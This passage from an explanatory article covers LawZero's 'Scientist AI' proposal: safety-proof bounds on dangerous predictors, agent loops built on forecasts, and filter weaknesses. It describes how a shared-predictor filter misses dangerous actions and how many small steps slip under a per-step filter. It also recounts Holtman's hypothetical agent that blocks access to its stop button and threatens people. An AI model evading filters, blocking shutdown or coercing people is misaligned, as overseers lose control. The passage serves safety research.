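If r were one in a billion and c were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. The proof is short, but its usefulness depends almost entirely on whether c and r are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that c should be small because nothing in training rewards harm, and that r should be small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors.

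They illustrate the second point with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 healthy users gradually, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as a guide to scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one misunderstanding about gradual influence led a predictor to approve all 10,000 replies, the share would be 1%. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band through experiments could refute the claim that r is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

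As of late 2026, LawZero has published this theory but no full-scale Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes the honest AI as something researchers are still building. In an April interview with podcast host Wiblin, Bengio said that the work would need much more engineering and computing power over the next year or two. By then, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but training a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions. Critics doubt that the method will work as well in practice as in theory, and expect it to arrive too late to matter.

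### When forecasts select actions

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero's plan is to increase the first while limiting the other two. Many customers want agents, however, so Bengio has begun to extend the design. He told Wiblin that users could ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve their goal and a safety goal, then choose actions accordingly:

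a* = argmax over a in A of P(both goals achieved | someone does a)

This is Karnofsky's loop, with the predictor as the world model and the two goals as the value function. The predictor may remain indifferent inside it. If a user resolved to do the opposite of whatever the system recommended, an adviser trying to bring about a result would change its recommendation, but an indifferent predictor would give the same probabilities as before. This indifference is useful because it removes the incentive to promote an action with false forecasts.

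The system as a whole is no longer indifferent to the effect of its answer, because the loop selects whatever achieves the goals. The loop also selects for forecasting errors, and a safety filter that uses the same predictor will miss dangerous actions that the predictor rates as safe, as happened in Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments.

Small risks can also add up when the loop runs repeatedly. Suppose the filter blocks any step that raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.5 or more, and the loop takes ten steps that each raise them by 0.4. The filter approves every step, but if the increases add, the odds rise by a factor of about 55, and a risk of 0.1% becomes about 5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the steps, but leave the details to future work.

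If software carries out the action with the best forecast even when nobody reads the forecasts, an erasure oracle's answers still affect the results that determine its reward. During an erasure, the software therefore has to choose an action without using those answers.

Holtman describes a related problem with an agent that plans as if its stop button did nothing. The agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, but it may still have other reasons to block people's access to it. For example, if the agent plans to get help by threatening people, it may find in its simulation that the threats work better once it has blocked access to the button.

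LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns all actions to code that is separate from the predictor and that people can audit, with a filter to block risky answers. The July 2026 version of the safety proof covers a single predictor behind that filter, but not agents built on the predictor or several interacting predictors. Bengio expects a modified form of training to give an agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor.
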